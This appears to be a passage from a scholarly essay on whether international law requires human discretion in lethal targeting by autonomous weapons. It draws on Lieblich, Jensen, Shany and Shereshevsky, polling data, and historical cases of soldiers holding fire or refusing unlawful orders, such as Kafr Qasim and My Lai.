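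Lieblich gives two reasons for the duty not to fix decisions in advance. The first is that respect requires a government to give some attention to a person's own case before doing something grave to her, and he thinks an autonomous weapon only factors her into a process that somebody designed earlier. The second is that people cannot foresee everything in a complex situation, so an authority that never adjusts will decide badly in the long run, even if its fixed rule sometimes gives the right answer.

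The arguments from quality and respect could lead to different conclusions if the technology improves. If an autonomous weapon made fewer mistakes than soldiers over many battles, with engineers revising its software after each one, the argument from quality would favour the weapon. Only the argument from respect would still count against it, and supporters of that argument would have to say how many extra deaths they would accept for the sake of respect. Lieblich faults other opponents of these weapons for ending up in this position, but his own argument does not entirely avoid it.

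Lawful air strikes also seem to fall short of the standard set by the argument from respect. In the bomb workshop example, planners estimated casualties next door from floor area and an assumed density of people, knowing nothing about the neighbours as individuals. The law of war permits such estimates. Lieblich could reply that the commander still considers that strike on that night, and could call it off on hearing about the wedding. The duty would then be to consider the case, which is weaker than a duty to consider each person but more plausible as an account of existing law.

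Lieblich's objection to autonomous weapons is also conditional. It applies "as long as" they lack true discretion, so software that could reflect on its own decisions might escape it. *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (Heller, 2023) challenges the idea, common to nearly every critique of these weapons, that they are unacceptable because they are not human. The condition partly protects Lieblich from this challenge, while Asaro's appeal to human understanding is more vulnerable to it. But Lieblich ends his presentation by calling human beings the only agents of true discretion, and it's unclear whether he means only that current technology lacks it or that machines always will.

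### Whether war is a form of administration

The first step fits the wars Lieblich expected in 2016 better than it fits the war in Ukraine. Lieblich expected armies to use autonomous weapons mostly against armed groups in failing states. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) notes that autonomous drones have since become important in Ukraine's defence against Russia. Civilians on both sides of that war have functioning governments, so the attacker has less of a gap in protection to fill. A weaker form of the argument could still hold, because a family under a drone depends on whoever controls it, whatever the family's own government can do.

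The European Court of Human Rights has changed its position on a closely related question, whether a state owes human rights duties to people its forces attack abroad. In *Al-Skeini* (2011), which Lieblich cites, the court held Britain answerable for killings by British soldiers in Basra. In 2021 it found that Russia had no jurisdiction over people caught in the active fighting in Georgia in 2008. In July 2025, ruling on the war in Ukraine, it held that people affected by Russia's planned military attacks did come within Russia's jurisdiction. The latest judgment supports Lieblich and Benvenisti, but only in Europe. The United States has long denied that its main human rights treaty binds its forces abroad.

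Even if armies have administrative duties, the rule against fettering may not be one of them. Lieblich calls the relevant principles of administrative law "widely accepted", and German law gives this some support. Since 2017 it has allowed fully automated administrative decisions, but only where a statute authorises them and the official has no discretion to exercise. To turn such rules into international law, though, one would have to show that most legal systems share them and that they make sense in combat. An official who grants licences uses a power that a legislature gave him for a public purpose. The laws of war, by contrast, mostly limit what a commander may do, and they don't make him a trustee for the people he attacks.

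Lieblich has another argument, which depends less on administrative law. He says that all people have equal moral worth, so a state may not treat foreign civilians in a way it would never treat its own. He cites a 1995 European Union directive that gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions "based solely on automated processing". If Europeans may not leave such decisions about each other to computers, he doubts that they may leave decisions about foreigners' lives to them. The principle is attractive, but the directive is weak evidence for it. It did not cover defence or state security, so it set no rule for how a European army should treat anyone. A better test would be whether a government would let such a weapon patrol one of its own cities during an invasion.

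### What *British Oxygen* allows

Lieblich cites *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* for the rule against fettering. The case was decided by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, in a judgment reported in 1971. The company had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders costing about £20 each and wanted an investment grant. The ministry's policy was to refuse grants for items costing less than £25. The House of Lords ruled against the company. Lord Reid said an authority that handles many similar applications may adopt a policy precise enough to be called a rule, provided it will always listen to "anyone with something new to say".

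Deciding by rule is therefore not in itself a breach. Rules of engagement usually pass Lord Reid's test. When a senior authority declares a group hostile, it sets a general policy, but a soldier who sees something odd can still hold fire.

Suppose a drone over a road is programmed to attack anyone who handles a buried explosive. A farmer is digging up a bomb there because his children walk to school that way. The program can respond to any feature its designers prepared it for, including some that a tired soldier would miss. But the more unusual the farmer's reason, the less likely the designers are to have prepared for it. The army has stopped listening, in Lord Reid's sense, if the drone has no link to a person who could understand the reason and stop the attack.

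If the drone first sends its pictures to an operator who has time to think and authority to stop it, the army probably passes the test. Lieblich would say that such a weapon may not be autonomous. The hard case is a drone programmed to hold fire and consult an operator only when a situation is unusual. Lieblich objects that recognising a situation as complex already takes discretion. He has a point, because the program may mistake the farmer for an ordinary bomber and fail to refer the case. But human officials must also sort routine cases from unusual ones and sometimes get it wrong, and *British Oxygen* does not require them to catch every exception.

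There are reasons to be stricter with weapons than with grants. British Oxygen could write to the ministry, but the farmer doesn't know that a decision is being made and can't present his case, so the attacker has to look for the new fact himself. A death also can't be reversed, whereas a ministry can still pay a grant late.

On this reading, *British Oxygen* supports a duty to stay open to unexpected facts. This duty is weaker than a duty to make a fresh decision about every target and would rule out only some uses of autonomous weapons. Lieblich rejects the reply that programmers or the deploying commander exercise the discretion earlier, because he thinks the duty applies at the moment of attack. The case supports him if new facts can arise between launch and strike.

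### Enemy soldiers, mines and missiles

The discussion so far concerns civilians. Many supporters of autonomous weapons would first use them at sea or in an empty desert, where everyone present is a fighter whom the law allows an army to attack because of his status. If the army needs no other reason to attack a particular soldier, it seems pointless to demand that somebody consider his case.

Lieblich replies that status is a legal shortcut and that the usual moral justification for killing soldiers is the threat they pose. He argues that if threat matters at all, some "kernel of discretion" must remain, because a soldier who has surrendered or is badly wounded is no longer a lawful target, and somebody has to judge whether that has happened. He also cites scholars who think the law should require armies to capture enemy soldiers when they safely can. In a 2006 judgment he cites, Israel's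 Supreme Court required the army to arrest rather than kill civilians who take part in fighting, where possible. He admits that a duty to capture soldiers is still mostly a proposal.

Lieblich's point about surrender is correct, but it does not fully support his view. Whether a man has his hands up is a question of fact, though sometimes a difficult one. An attacker must answer it correctly, but that is different from having to weigh whether to spare a soldier who is still fighting. The duty to exercise discretion is much weaker against a tank column in open desert than in a town, and it hardly applies to an incoming missile with nobody aboard. Lieblich's better reply is that few battlefields are likely to be so empty, and in wars against armed groups the difficult part is often identifying who is a fighter.

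Another problem is that the argument might seem to prohibit ordinary weapons such as rifles, since a soldier can't reconsider a shot after firing it. Lieblich answers that the time between firing and impact is negligible for bullets, artillery rounds and ballistic rockets, while an autonomous weapon may operate for long periods in which circumstances change. But some lawful weapons fall between these two groups, such as cruise missiles, which can fly for more than an hour, and mines, which can stay armed for months.

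Lieblich accepts the comparison with mines and suggests that mines may be unlawful for the same reason. He also sees a difference in how people use the two. A commander knows that a mine is stupid and allows for that, but may trust a weapon that appears to exercise discretion and stop exercising his own. This prediction seems plausible, but he offers no evidence for it. The treaties on mines do not go as far as his principle. More than 160 states have banned anti-personnel mines, which are triggered by a person's presence or contact, but anti-vehicle mines remain lawful under certain conditions. States have accepted some bound discretion when they judged the danger to civilians low enough. This counts against treating every autonomous weapon as unlawful and suggests instead limiting how long, where and against what such weapons may operate.

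### Jensen's reply

Eric Talbot Jensen, an American law professor, rejects the search for a human decision-maker. In *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (2020), he concludes that Article 57 prescribes an analysis but doesn't require a human to carry it out. He judges an attack by whether it complies with the targeting rules, and thinks that if a machine can comply better than a person, the law should welcome it. He would replace the standard of the "best application humanly possible" with the "best application possible".

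Jensen quotes a 2019 speech by Paul Ney, then the Pentagon's chief lawyer, who said that treaties on the law of war "do not seek to enhance 'human control' as such". Ney regarded human control as one useful way to comply with the law but saw no value in it for its own sake. The ICRC disagrees and reads the rules as requiring context-specific judgments by the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks. It wants any software used in attacks to leave them able to make those judgments.

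Jensen agrees with Lieblich that the duty of "constant care" is continuous and covers military operations generally, including a driverless supply truck that might hit a pedestrian. He was one of the experts behind the Tallinn Manual, a guide to how international law applies to cyber operations, which took "constant" to require awareness of the situation at all times. Jensen concludes that the people who design and use an autonomous system must ensure that it can take constant care. Lieblich argues that care includes discretion, so an army cannot hand the duty to a system that has none. The phrase "constant care" does not settle which of them is right. A parent who must take constant care of a child may use a baby monitor but may not leave the child alone with one, and lawyers will disagree about whether using an autonomous weapon is more like using the monitor or leaving the child alone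 with it.

Article 57 also refers to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", which could be read as evidence against Jensen's view. He points out that when states negotiated the treaty in the 1970s, they argued about rank, not about whether people or machines should decide. Switzerland, for example, feared that the wording would burden junior officers with decisions that belonged to their superiors.

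This history shows that the drafters assumed humans would make the decisions. Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, finds the same assumption across the older treaties, for instance in the requirement that a militia be commanded by "a person responsible for his subordinates". *Exercising Cognitive Agency* (2025), a Harvard Law School study, goes further, arguing that existing law arguably presupposes that only humans can administer the performance of its obligations. Masahiro Kurosaki, whom Jensen quotes, counters that this human-centred approach is merely a product of history.

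An assumption is weaker than a rule, but states do not always feel free to ignore assumptions. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic required every moving vehicle to have a driver. When driverless cars became practical, its parties added an article, in force since 2022, on when an automated system may satisfy that requirement. The comparison isn't exact, because the convention stated its requirement explicitly, but it shows that states sometimes prefer to amend a treaty written for people before letting machines replace them.

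Jensen's other main argument is less convincing. Jensen (2020), in *The (Erroneous) Requirement for Human Judgment (and Error)*, surveys the positions of states, finds no consensus that a human must decide, and infers that the law does not currently require it. Greece and Germany, for instance, think the law demands some human control, while the United States does not. Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes delegations as still sharply divided at the UN talks that ended in March 2026. Lack of consensus is good evidence that states have not created a new rule, but Lieblich and the ICRC are interpreting an existing one. A treaty doesn't lose its meaning because its parties disagree about it, since any state could then escape an obligation by disputing it.

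The law also regulates more than results. Under the Galić test, proportionality depends on the harm an attacker could expect, not on the harm that followed. Someone must have formed an expectation, or at least been in a position to form one. In 2016 Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, repeated a claim by the British campaign organisation Article 36 that machines calculate but do not make "legal judgments". Jensen could answer that a program's estimate of civilian deaths is as good as an expectation. But the test refers to a reasonably well-informed person, and it is hard to apply if no person assessed the attack at any stage.

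This argument does not establish that the person must assess each target just before the strike. *So Man Created Robot in His Own Image*, an article on autonomous weapons and the law of armed conflict, takes a position between Jensen and Lieblich, arguing that the law requires a reasonable human assessment somewhere in the decision cycle but that where it must occur is an open question. This position seems to fit the treaty's text better than either of the stronger views.

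### The Martens clause and public opinion

The Martens clause also counts against Jensen's inference that states are free where no rule binds them. The clause, named after the Russian delegate Friedrich Martens, comes from the preamble to the 1899 Hague rules on land warfare. Under its modern version, in Article 1 of Additional Protocol I, custom, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience" still protect civilians and combatants in cases that no treaty covers. The lack of a treaty ban therefore does not by itself make a weapon lawful.

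Lawyers disagree about how much more the clause does. On a modest reading, it reminds states that custom still binds them and helps judges interpret unclear rules. On an ambitious reading, humanity and public conscience can prohibit a weapon by themselves. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the clause "an effective means of addressing the rapid evolution of military technology", but did not find those weapons unlawful in every circumstance. The clause is therefore unlikely to be enough to prohibit a drone. Supporters of autonomous weapons can also argue that the clause doesn't apply, because Article 57 and the other targeting rules already cover any attack.

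Appeals to "humanity" don't necessarily lead to a human decision in each case either. Saxon links the principle of humanity to human dignity and concludes that people should make the decision when humanity and military necessity conflict, such as when an attack would also kill civilians. But he thinks human involvement is unnecessary in gathering information and in close-quarters combat, where soldiers act largely on instinct. The exception for close-quarters combat covers some of the quickest decisions to kill, which Lieblich's argument would leave to people.

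Evidence about the public's conscience is easier to collect. In January 2026 the polling company Ipsos surveyed 9,000 people using questions from Jungherr and colleagues, with 1,000 respondents each in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States. On a seven-point scale, respondents rated how appropriate they found six military uses of AI, ranging from analysing satellite images to a defence system that destroys enemy units without human intervention. The fully autonomous lethal system had the least support in all nine countries. Support fell more between software that suggests attack options and software that kills by itself than it did between the comparable non-lethal uses.

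That supports the claim that people care about human control over killing, but it does not show that they condemn its absence. On a scale from 1 to 7, average support for the autonomous system fell below the midpoint of 4 only in the United Kingdom, where it was 3.89. The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5, which would put the British average above it too. Elsewhere the average respondent found the system at least slightly more appropriate than not, which is a poor basis for saying that public conscience forbids it.

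The researchers also asked people whether they agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control and that lethal autonomous weapons are morally unacceptable. Those who agreed were less supportive of the autonomous system, with a standardised association of -0.17. Belief that AI benefits society had a much stronger association with support, at 0.74. Unexpectedly, people who saw greater risks in AI were somewhat more supportive. The researchers suggest that people who fear AI may expect their enemies to use it and want their own country to have it too. Such support would reflect fear of falling behind more than a moral judgment about the weapon.

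The question may well have understated the opposition, because it described a defensive system attacking enemy units on a battlefield and did not mention civilians. The researchers expect that answers about an offensive weapon would have depended more on whether people object to lethal autonomy on principle. The sample also left out Ukraine, Russia and Israel, where people have more experience of such weapons or of the wars in which they might be used. The researchers also did not ask whether people would still want a human to decide if the machine killed fewer civilians, which is the case where Lieblich and Jensen disagree most.

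## The view that people must be free to hold fire

Lieblich and Benvenisti think the law obliges an attacker to consider each case before he kills. Other writers care more about the soldier who has considered the case and knows he may lawfully shoot, but holds fire. Many of their examples come from *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), in which the American philosopher Michael Walzer gathered soldiers' accounts of having an enemy in their sights and finding it hard to kill him.

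### Walzer's naked soldiers

During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell went out to snipe at the enemy trenches. A man jumped out of one, presumably with a message for an officer, and ran along the parapet half-dressed, holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell didn't fire. In the account that Shany and Shereshevsky quote, he admits that he was a poor shot and unlikely to hit a running man at a hundred yards, but he says the trousers were part of the reason. He had come to shoot "Fascists", and "a man who is holding up his trousers isn't a 'Fascist'".

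Walzer's other cases include a soldier lighting a cigarette, a German at Anzio in Italy who was enjoying the spring weather and didn't notice that he was exposed, and a German taking a bath. The poet Robert Graves, then a British officer on the Western Front, saw the bather through a telescopic sight. He disliked the idea of shooting a naked man, so he handed the rifle to his sergeant, who killed the bather.

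The law protected none of these men, since none had surrendered or been wounded. Blum (2010) notes in *The Dispensable Lives of Soldiers* that Walzer accepted, uncomfortably, that a soldier swimming naked in a lake is a legitimate target. Walzer still thought the refusals to shoot went "to the heart of the war convention", his term for the rules and customs of fighting. In his view, a soldier who holds fire in this way recognises the enemy as a person whose life is worth as much as his own.

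Orwell's man lived, while the bather died a moment later because the sergeant didn't share Graves's reluctance. Graves's restraint saved no life, but it still achieved something if restraint matters because of what killing does to the person who kills.

### The ability to do otherwise

The political philosopher Alex Leveringhaus is mainly concerned with the person who kills. In *What's So Bad About Killer Robots?* (2016), he describes autonomous weapons as carrying out targeting decisions that their human programmers have made, and objects that they replace human agency with artificial agency. A soldier about to fire can still choose not to, perhaps because he pities "the poor sod" in front of him. The weapon may select one enemy over another in ways its programmer didn't foresee, but it will carry out its program.

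In *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, Leveringhaus (2022) answers several objections to this argument. One is that, because enemy combatants have no right to be spared, it is unclear what is wrong with a weapon that never spares them. He replies that rights are not the whole of morality, and that killing is rarely desirable even when it is permissible. Combatants often die because they were in the wrong place, without having done anything.

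Modern weapons have also moved many soldiers so far from their targets that they have little chance to relent. Leveringhaus gives the example of NATO pilots who bombed from 15,000 feet during the Kosovo war and never saw the people below. He says a pilot must still decide to release the bomb. But he accepts that if an operator has almost no time to override a weapon, an autonomous weapon may not be much worse. He concludes that many accepted weapons are more troubling than people assume.

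He thinks nobody owes the enemy mercy, so a machine that fails to relent wrongs no one. This leads to his most important concession, that using the machine could be justified if it saved enough lives. He therefore claims only that the loss of human agency makes these weapons harder to justify.

Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who was the United Nations special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, put more weight on the people who would die. He spoke of moments when a soldier thinks "it's lawful, but it's awful" and holds back. He argued that if armies set autonomous weapons to use all the force the law allows, the weapons will kill some people whom soldiers would have spared. He also thought that such weapons wrong their targets by leaving them no one whose humanity they could appeal to, even if the appeal failed.

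Heyns's point about lives depends on how often soldiers hold back, whereas Leveringhaus's point about agency would still apply even if they hardly ever did. His argument is therefore harder to refute with evidence, but it also gives him less to weigh against the lives of civilians whom a more accurate weapon would save.

### A law that permits force without commanding it

Shany and Shereshevsky draw on both writers but add an argument about the structure of the law. They assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons will comply with IHL at least as well as soldiers do. This lets them set aside malfunctions and mistaken identity and ask what would be lost even if the weapons worked.

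IHL applies after the rules against starting wars have already failed. Its drafters could not abolish war, so they tried to limit the suffering. Because the law permits attacks without requiring them, Shany and Shereshevsky see a gap between a "ceiling" and a "floor". The ceiling is all the harm that the law authorises, and the floor is the harm that armies actually do under that authority. ("Floor" is a slightly odd word for it, since nothing stops an army from doing less.)

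The gap consists of everyone whom a soldier or government could lawfully have killed but didn't. A soldier may have felt compassion or confusion, or had no reason he could name. A government may have wanted to limit the killing to make reconciliation easier afterwards. Shany and Shereshevsky think this gap is essential to making war more humane and that scholars have neglected it.

If an army programs a weapon to attack every lawful target it identifies, its attacks break no rule, but the army has turned a permission into something like an order. In the extreme case, the army would use all permissible force against all lawful targets all the time.

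This requires the army to write such a program and to have enough weapons to carry it out. Missiles are expensive, and a commander may send one drone over one road for two hours and leave the rest of the enemy army alone, so the gap would probably not close across a whole war. It could still close within the area and period for which the weapon was launched, and Orwell's man was running in such an area.

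Their other argument ties human dignity to choice. They borrow the philosopher Joseph Raz's idea that an autonomous person is partly the author of his own life. A soldier who can refuse to pull the trigger is more than a part in a machine, and his target can still hope to be spared. Shany and Shereshevsky want to preserve the choice itself, even when someone exercises it on a whim. They avoid resting the argument on compassion because soldiers also feel anger and cruelty.

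I find the claim about the soldier easier to accept than the one about the target.

A man who never sees the drone has no time to hope, and neither does a man shot by a distant sniper. If an uncertain outcome were enough to preserve dignity, a soldier under shellfire would keep his because some shells fail to explode. Shany and Shereshevsky would presumably answer that the hope has to be in another person. But then it matters whether that person would ever relent. The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, whom Heller quotes, doubts that a terror bombing is any less cruel because the aircraft's commander might in principle have shown mercy.

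Shany and Shereshevsky do not claim that existing IHL clearly bans these weapons. A ban could rest on the general principle of humanity, but they warn that military lawyers could use the same method to stretch the principle of military necessity, for instance to justify attacks on a group's financial assets. They see more support in human rights law. In 2019 the UN Human Rights Committee, of which Heyns and Shany were both members, said that the right to life includes a life with dignity. It added that states should not develop or use autonomous weapons lacking "human compassion and judgment" unless they have established that such use is lawful. The committee raised these questions without answering them, and it did not mention the freedom to hold fire. Shany and Shereshevsky would prefer a new treaty.

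They attach two caveats to the argument. If autonomous weapons reduced suffering dramatically, that benefit could outweigh the loss of choice. The argument would also weaken if engineers could build restraint into the weapon, though the authors see few signs that states plan to do so. The argument does not extend to decision support systems, since an operator can still decline the target the software recommends.

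### An invented example

Suppose there are 100 enemy soldiers in an area, all lawful targets, and an army could send either people or a machine. For simplicity, assume every attack kills one person.

| | People | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy soldiers killed | 80 | 100 |
| Civilians killed by mistake | 3 | 1 |
| Total deaths | 83 | 101 |

The machine does better by the usual legal measure. About 1 percent of the people it kills are civilians, compared with 3.6 percent for the human force, but it kills 18 more people in total.

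The machine would spare 2 more civilians, while people would spare 20 more enemy soldiers. Using people is better only if a soldier's life counts for more than a tenth of a civilian's. The law of proportionality doesn't help set that weight, because it normally counts an enemy fighter's death as part of the military advantage rather than as a harm to be minimised.

Blum, a Harvard law professor, thinks this way of counting is wrong. She observes that critics of a war usually ask how many civilians an army has killed and almost never how many soldiers. In 1991, American aircraft attacked Iraqi troops retreating from Kuwait along what reporters called the "Highway of Death". The sight sickened some officers, but the law allows attacks on retreating troops and does not distinguish volunteers from conscripts. Blum argues that if all lives have value, limiting the killing of enemy soldiers is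 worthwhile, and that a blanket permission to kill them makes armies callous about part of the harm that war does to people.

In this example, her conclusion holds even if a soldier's life counts for only a tenth as much as a civilian's. But it depends on how much restraint people show. If they had attacked 98 of the 100 soldiers, they would have spared only two soldiers while causing two extra civilian deaths. The machine would then be the better choice unless a soldier's life counted for at least as much as a civilian's.

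### Whether anyone owes an enemy his life

Under the ICRC's 2009 guidance on necessary force, sparing an enemy is sometimes a duty rather than a choice. The guidance gives the example of an unarmed civilian who sits in a restaurant and passes targeting information to an attacking air force by radio or phone. If the other side firmly controls the area, its troops may be able to arrest him without extra risk instead of killing him. No treaty rule explicitly states this duty. As Shany and Shereshevsky explain, the guidance bases it on the principles of humanity and military necessity.

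Ryan Goodman, an American law professor, defended a similar duty in 2013. He argued that IHL contains an implicit norm of minimising harm, which in some circumstances requires fighters to capture or wound an enemy instead of killing him. Jean Pictet, a leading ICRC lawyer, had written decades earlier that soldiers should not wound an enemy they can capture, or kill one they can wound.

W. Hays Parks, the US Army lawyer, subtitled his critique of the guidance "No Mandate, No Expertise, and Legally Incorrect". The ICRC had convened experts to clarify when civilians lose their protection by joining the fighting, and Parks objected that it used the project to announce limits on force against lawful targets. He thought these limits belonged to policing. Michael Schmitt, another American military law scholar, replied to Goodman that IHL contains no such duty, express or implied.

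Parks and Schmitt have the better case on the law as it stands. A principle of humanity can explain why a rule exists without being a rule that binds soldiers. Shany and Shereshevsky report that key states and commentators largely rejected the guidance, and Blum notes that its own text records resistance among the experts who took part.

Blum proposes changing the law so that soldiers normally remain lawful targets but lose that status when they pose no real threat, much as civilians lose their protection when they join the fighting. She would also require attackers to capture or disable an enemy instead of killing him wherever feasible. Her main worry is whether troops could apply these tests in battle. She argues that armies already gather information on individuals to tell fighters from civilians, and could use the same technology to tell dangerous fighters from harmless ones.

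Blum's proposal would help the man in the bath, but it conflicts with Shany and Shereshevsky's argument for protecting someone's freedom to decide whether to spare him. If the law required soldiers to spare him, they wouldn't need discretion to do so, and a machine that could recognise a harmless man might obey the rule better than a frightened recruit.

### Anger as well as pity

Heller accepts that soldiers sometimes show compassion, but he thinks its defenders overlook the emotions that come with it and lead soldiers to kill people they have no right to kill. He cites a list of 20 places where armed groups or governments were each deliberately killing more than 1,000 civilians a year. He also points out that compassion can't prevent accidental deaths, because a soldier who mistakes a farmer for a fighter doesn't know the farmer is a civilian.

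He adds that the naked soldier stories belong to an older kind of war. A crew that fires a rocket at a target 50 miles away will not see whether a soldier is dressed. Drone operators do watch people, sometimes for hours, but Heller says that the figures on their screens may be little more than moving smudges.

These points seriously weaken the claim that human feeling makes war gentler on the whole. They do less to weaken the argument of Shany and Shereshevsky, who already assume that the machine commits fewer violations and argue that something is lost anyway. Massacres are among the harms that a law-abiding machine would prevent, and Shany and Shereshevsky's first caveat allows for that benefit. Heller shows that the benefit could be very large, so the caveat might be decisive in many real wars.

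### What mercy costs other people

At Anzio, British soldiers frightened a German away instead of shooting him. Heller reports that their sergeant said they should have killed the man, because he would now tell his friends exactly where the British trenches were.

In *No Right To Mercy*, Zając (2020) bases an objection on this kind of drawback. He reviews several arguments from dignity and thinks that only the one about mercy stands on its own. By mercy he means sparing a combatant whom one may lawfully kill. He denies that enemies have a right to it, and doubts that it usually does good.

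Zając's main example is General Ulysses Grant, who watched Confederate troops escape across a bridge in 1865, during the American Civil War. Grant held back his artillery because he "had not the heart" to fire on defeated, fleeing men, and because he hoped to capture them soon. Over the next week those troops fought his own in some of the most desperate combat of the war, and Grant worried that they would get away and become guerrillas. Grant at least knew the wider situation and had the authority to put his men at risk, while a private who spares an enemy usually lacks both that knowledge and that authority. Zając concludes that when ordinary soldiers on the just side of a war show mercy, they probably do more harm than good on average. If their side is unjust, he thinks they shouldn't be fighting at all.

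The invented example can include this risk. Suppose that each of the 20 spared soldiers has a one in ten chance of later killing one of the attackers. Two more expected deaths then count against the human force. If attackers' lives count the same as civilians' lives, restraint is better only if an enemy soldier's life is worth more than a fifth of a civilian's, rather than a tenth. The objection therefore makes restraint harder to justify but does not settle whether it is justified.

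Zając himself allows exceptions. In the First World War, which he considers unjust on both sides, conscripts who held their fire could start a local truce that saved lives in both trenches. Child soldiers and people forced to fight under threat of death are innocent in a way that volunteers are not. He cites the American writer Paul Scharre, whose small unit in Afghanistan was watching a village when the Taliban used a child of about six as a spotter. The soldiers never considered shooting the child, although letting the child go could have led to an attack on them.

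He thinks commanders could deal with most such cases by changing the weapons' rules of engagement, and that human soldiers nearby could take back control when the rules prove too simple. He also weakens his own objection by pointing out that a machine has no life to protect, so an army that sends machines to the front can take greater risks to capture people. The sergeant at Anzio was worried about his men, and sparing the German would have been much less risky if there had been only robots in the trench.

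### Soldiers under orders

International humanitarian law doesn't command anyone to attack, but a commander may order a platoon to fire on a lawful target, and the soldiers then have no authority to decline merely because they would rather not. Article 99 of the American military code makes it a crime, with a maximum penalty of death, for a service member in the presence of the enemy to wilfully fail to do his utmost to engage enemy troops whom it is his duty to engage.

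This is a problem for the claim that the law's structure protects the soldier's choice. As Dworkin's point about authority suggests, a soldier can have discretion under IHL but none under his orders. The permission in IHL belongs to the whole army, and a general who keeps his drones on the ground uses it just as much as Orwell did. Shany and Shereshevsky recognise this when they say that the choice lies with the soldier "and others in the chain of command". But if a general's choice is enough to respect the law's structure, it doesn't follow that a person must be free to hold fire at the moment of attack.

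Leveringhaus has an easier answer, because he is concerned with a soldier's ability to hold fire, not his authority to do so. A soldier under orders can still aim high, claim that he lost sight of the man, or refuse and accept the punishment. No order entirely removes that ability. This argument is uncomfortable for an army to defend, though, because it means valuing the fact that soldiers sometimes disobey lawful orders. The dignity argument has the same problem when the soldier has orders to fire.

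The problem does not arise in many of the naked soldier cases, because nobody had ordered the soldier to shoot that particular man. Commanders rarely specify every shot, and an infantryman often has discretion over whether to fire at someone who wanders into view. The argument is most convincing in those cases and weaker for a bomber crew with assigned coordinates, because their commander has already made the choice.

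### How often soldiers hold fire

How many lives this freedom saves depends on how often people use it. The most famous evidence comes from S.L.A. Marshall, a US Army historian of the Second World War. In *Men Against Fire* (1947) he claimed that in an average infantry company no more than about 15 percent of the men fired at the enemy during an engagement, or perhaps 25 percent in the best units. He attributed this partly to fear and isolation and partly to a deep reluctance to kill. If he was right, people leave far more of their lawful targets alive than the 20 in the invented example.

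Historians have good reasons to distrust the figure. Marshall said he based it on group interviews with about 400 companies soon after they had fought, but he later gave different totals. In 1988 the historian Roger Spiller reported that Marshall's surviving field notebooks show no sign of the statistics he would have needed. An officer who had accompanied him to many of the interviews could not remember him asking who had fired. The historian Robert Engen later studied questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers completed during the war and found little support for Marshall's claim. Some soldiers did not fire, but nobody can recover a reliable percentage from Marshall's work.

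Even an accurate count of the soldiers who didn't fire would not show how many held back out of mercy. A man may also hold fire because he is terrified, can't see anyone, or doesn't want to reveal his position. The count would have included both Orwell that morning and a soldier hiding at the bottom of the trench.

The opposite statistic has a similar flaw. Heller writes that nearly 90 percent of soldiers will kill in combat when the law entitles them to, and concludes that the mere possibility of compassion counts for little. But the 90 percent in his source is the share of soldiers in Vietnam who shot at the enemy. A soldier who shoots may not kill anyone, and one who fires in one battle may spare a man the next morning. Neither number measures the share of lawful targets that soldiers deliberately spare.

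There is better evidence that whole units sometimes held back. The British sociologist Tony Ashworth used diaries, letters and memoirs from the First World War to document what soldiers called "live and let live". In quiet sectors, opposing troops avoided firing at mealtimes, or shelled the same spot at the same hour so that the other side could keep clear. They did this mostly because the enemy did the same, and only partly out of sympathy. Senior commanders disliked the arrangement and broke it up by ordering raids, which forced the men to kill people they had been leaving alone.

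## The view that someone must be able to refuse and to answer

When headquarters ordered a soldier on one of those trench raids, he had to go, because raiding an enemy trench is lawful. If his officer had then told him to shoot prisoners, today's law would require him to refuse. Some writers think the main reason to keep people in charge of force is that a person might refuse such an order, and can be tried for obeying it.

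### The duty to refuse, and how little it covers

On 29 October 1956, the day Israel invaded Egypt's Sinai peninsula, the Israeli army moved the evening curfew up to 5 p.m. in several Arab villages inside Israel. Villagers at work in the fields did not know about the change. Major Shmuel Malinki of the Border Police told his officers to shoot anyone they found outdoors after that hour. When one of them asked about people coming home from work, Malinki replied with an Arabic blessing for the dead. At Kafr Qasim, a platoon under Lieutenant Gabriel Dahan carried out the order and killed nearly 50 people, about half of them children. Several officers in other villages had the same order but let latecomers go home.

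In 1958 a military court convicted eight of the men and rejected their plea that they had obeyed orders. Judge Benjamin Halevy wrote that a "black flag" flies above a manifestly unlawful order. Its illegality must be obvious to anyone who isn't blind or corrupt, not only to a legal expert. His test therefore also gives soldiers a defence if they obey an order whose illegality only a lawyer could see.

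Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, contains a similar rule. An order excuses a war crime only if the soldier had a legal duty to obey it, he did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. An order to commit genocide or a crime against humanity always counts as manifestly unlawful. The article only takes away an excuse and leaves the duty to disobey to national law, but this distinction makes little practical difference to a soldier who faces prison for obeying.

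Few targeting decisions fall under this duty. If analysts mistake farmers for bomb-makers, or a commander gives too little weight to the family next door, the resulting air strike may be unlawful, but the pilot cannot tell that from what he sees. Commanders disagree about how much civilian harm is "excessive", so only a grossly disproportionate attack is likely to look manifestly unlawful to the crew. The duty is much clearer for a soldier ordered to shoot prisoners or a family walking home.

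### My Lai

On 16 March 1968 an American infantry company entered the Vietnamese village of My Lai, expecting to fight an enemy battalion. The company met no resistance and killed between 347 and 504 unarmed people. Lieutenant William Calley ordered his men to push villagers into a ditch and shoot them. Some obeyed, but Robert Maples, a machine gunner, testified that he refused Calley's order to fire into the ditch.

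Calley said he had been following the orders of his captain, Ernest Medina, who denied giving them. The military judge told the jury that such an order would be no excuse if "a man of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known it was unlawful. The jury convicted Calley in 1971 of murdering at least 22 people. His lawyers argued on appeal that the judge's standard was unfair to the least intelligent soldiers. The appeal court upheld the conviction in 1973, reasoning that even the most ignorant man in the army must have known he was not allowed to kill infants and unarmed captives.

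Hugh Thompson, a helicopter pilot, saw the bodies from the air. He landed between the American soldiers and a group of villagers hiding in a bunker, and told his two crewmen to fire on the soldiers if they shot at the villagers. He persuaded other pilots to fly about ten people out, and his crew pulled a living child from the ditch. His reports to his superiors helped bring about the order to cease fire.

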